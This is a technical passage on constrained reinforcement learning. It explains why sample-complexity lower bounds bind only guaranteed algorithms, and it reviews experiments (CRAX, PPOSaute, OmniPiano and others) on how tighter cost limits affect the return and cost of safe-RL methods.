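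### From hard instances to neural networks

A real task can be far easier than the problems constructed to prove the lower bounds, even when both have the same slack.

The bounds extend to any richer class of problems that contains the hard tabular ones. An algorithm that is reliable on every problem in such a class is also reliable on the hard tabular problems, so in the worst case it needs at least the number of samples given by the bounds, even if it uses a neural network.

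But the argument restricts only algorithms that come with such a guarantee. Most deep reinforcement learning methods don't, so the theorems don't predict how well they will do. A network may learn a regular task from little data because what it learns in one state applies to many others, or it may still violate an easy constraint after a billion steps because the optimization got stuck.

### Experiments with tighter limits

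Several recent experiments hold the task fixed and vary the limit. In most of these simulated tasks, an agent that does nothing probably has a cost near zero. If so, the margin is close to the limit, and lowering the limit reduces the margin by about the same amount.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual method for neural networks, with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each limit on all their tasks. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the score much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

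This asymmetry is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that tighter limits require more samples. The best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, so tightening the limit lowers that reward by at least as much as an equal loosening raises it, even for a learner that knows the transition probabilities. To isolate the effect of the margin on learning, an experiment would have to find the best achievable reward at each limit and count the samples needed to get close to it. Tomilin and colleagues instead report the final score after a fixed amount of training, as most such experiments do.

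The effect of a tighter limit varies widely from task to task. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tests PPOSaute, a method that shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains, with cost limits of 25 and 5 in 22 environments. The lower limit reduced the mean cost in every environment and usually either reduced the return or left it unchanged. The policies met the limit of 5 in five of the six speed-control tasks but in none of the 16 navigation tasks. The table gives three of the results.

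| Task | Return, limit 25 | Return, limit 5 | Cost, limit 25 | Cost, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (speed control) | 5,986 | 5,896 | 20.4 | 2.7 |
| CarGoal2 (navigation) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| CarButton2 (navigation) | 0.0 | −0.1 | 40.0 | 18.1 |

For the humanoid, cutting the limit to one fifth reduced the return by only 1.5%, so the return can't depend steeply on the limit over most of that range. In CarButton2, the method failed to meet either limit and got no reward under either, so we can learn little from these results about the effect of the margin.

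In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the limit over a wider range. Their simulated robot plays the piano with four hands, and its cost measures excessive motor power. They trained two algorithms, CPO and CUP, with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, using three random seeds for each. After 5 million steps, both algorithms still had mean costs above the strictest limit. CPO earned less reward and played less accurately under the two stricter limits than under the two looser ones. CUP showed no such pattern, and its accuracy was lowest under the loosest limit. If the margin were the main source of difficulty, the loosest limit should have been the easiest. Something else must also have affected CUP, perhaps unstable training or chance differences between seeds.

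Published results may underrepresent tight limits, because researchers often choose limits that current methods can meet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) normally sets a separate limit for each task so that none is too loose or too tight. When the paper applies a single limit of 20 to every task, returns in the Push and Button tasks fall to near zero for all four methods. PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true costs earns 1.8 in Push and 2.6 in Button, compared with 23.5 in the navigation task Goal.
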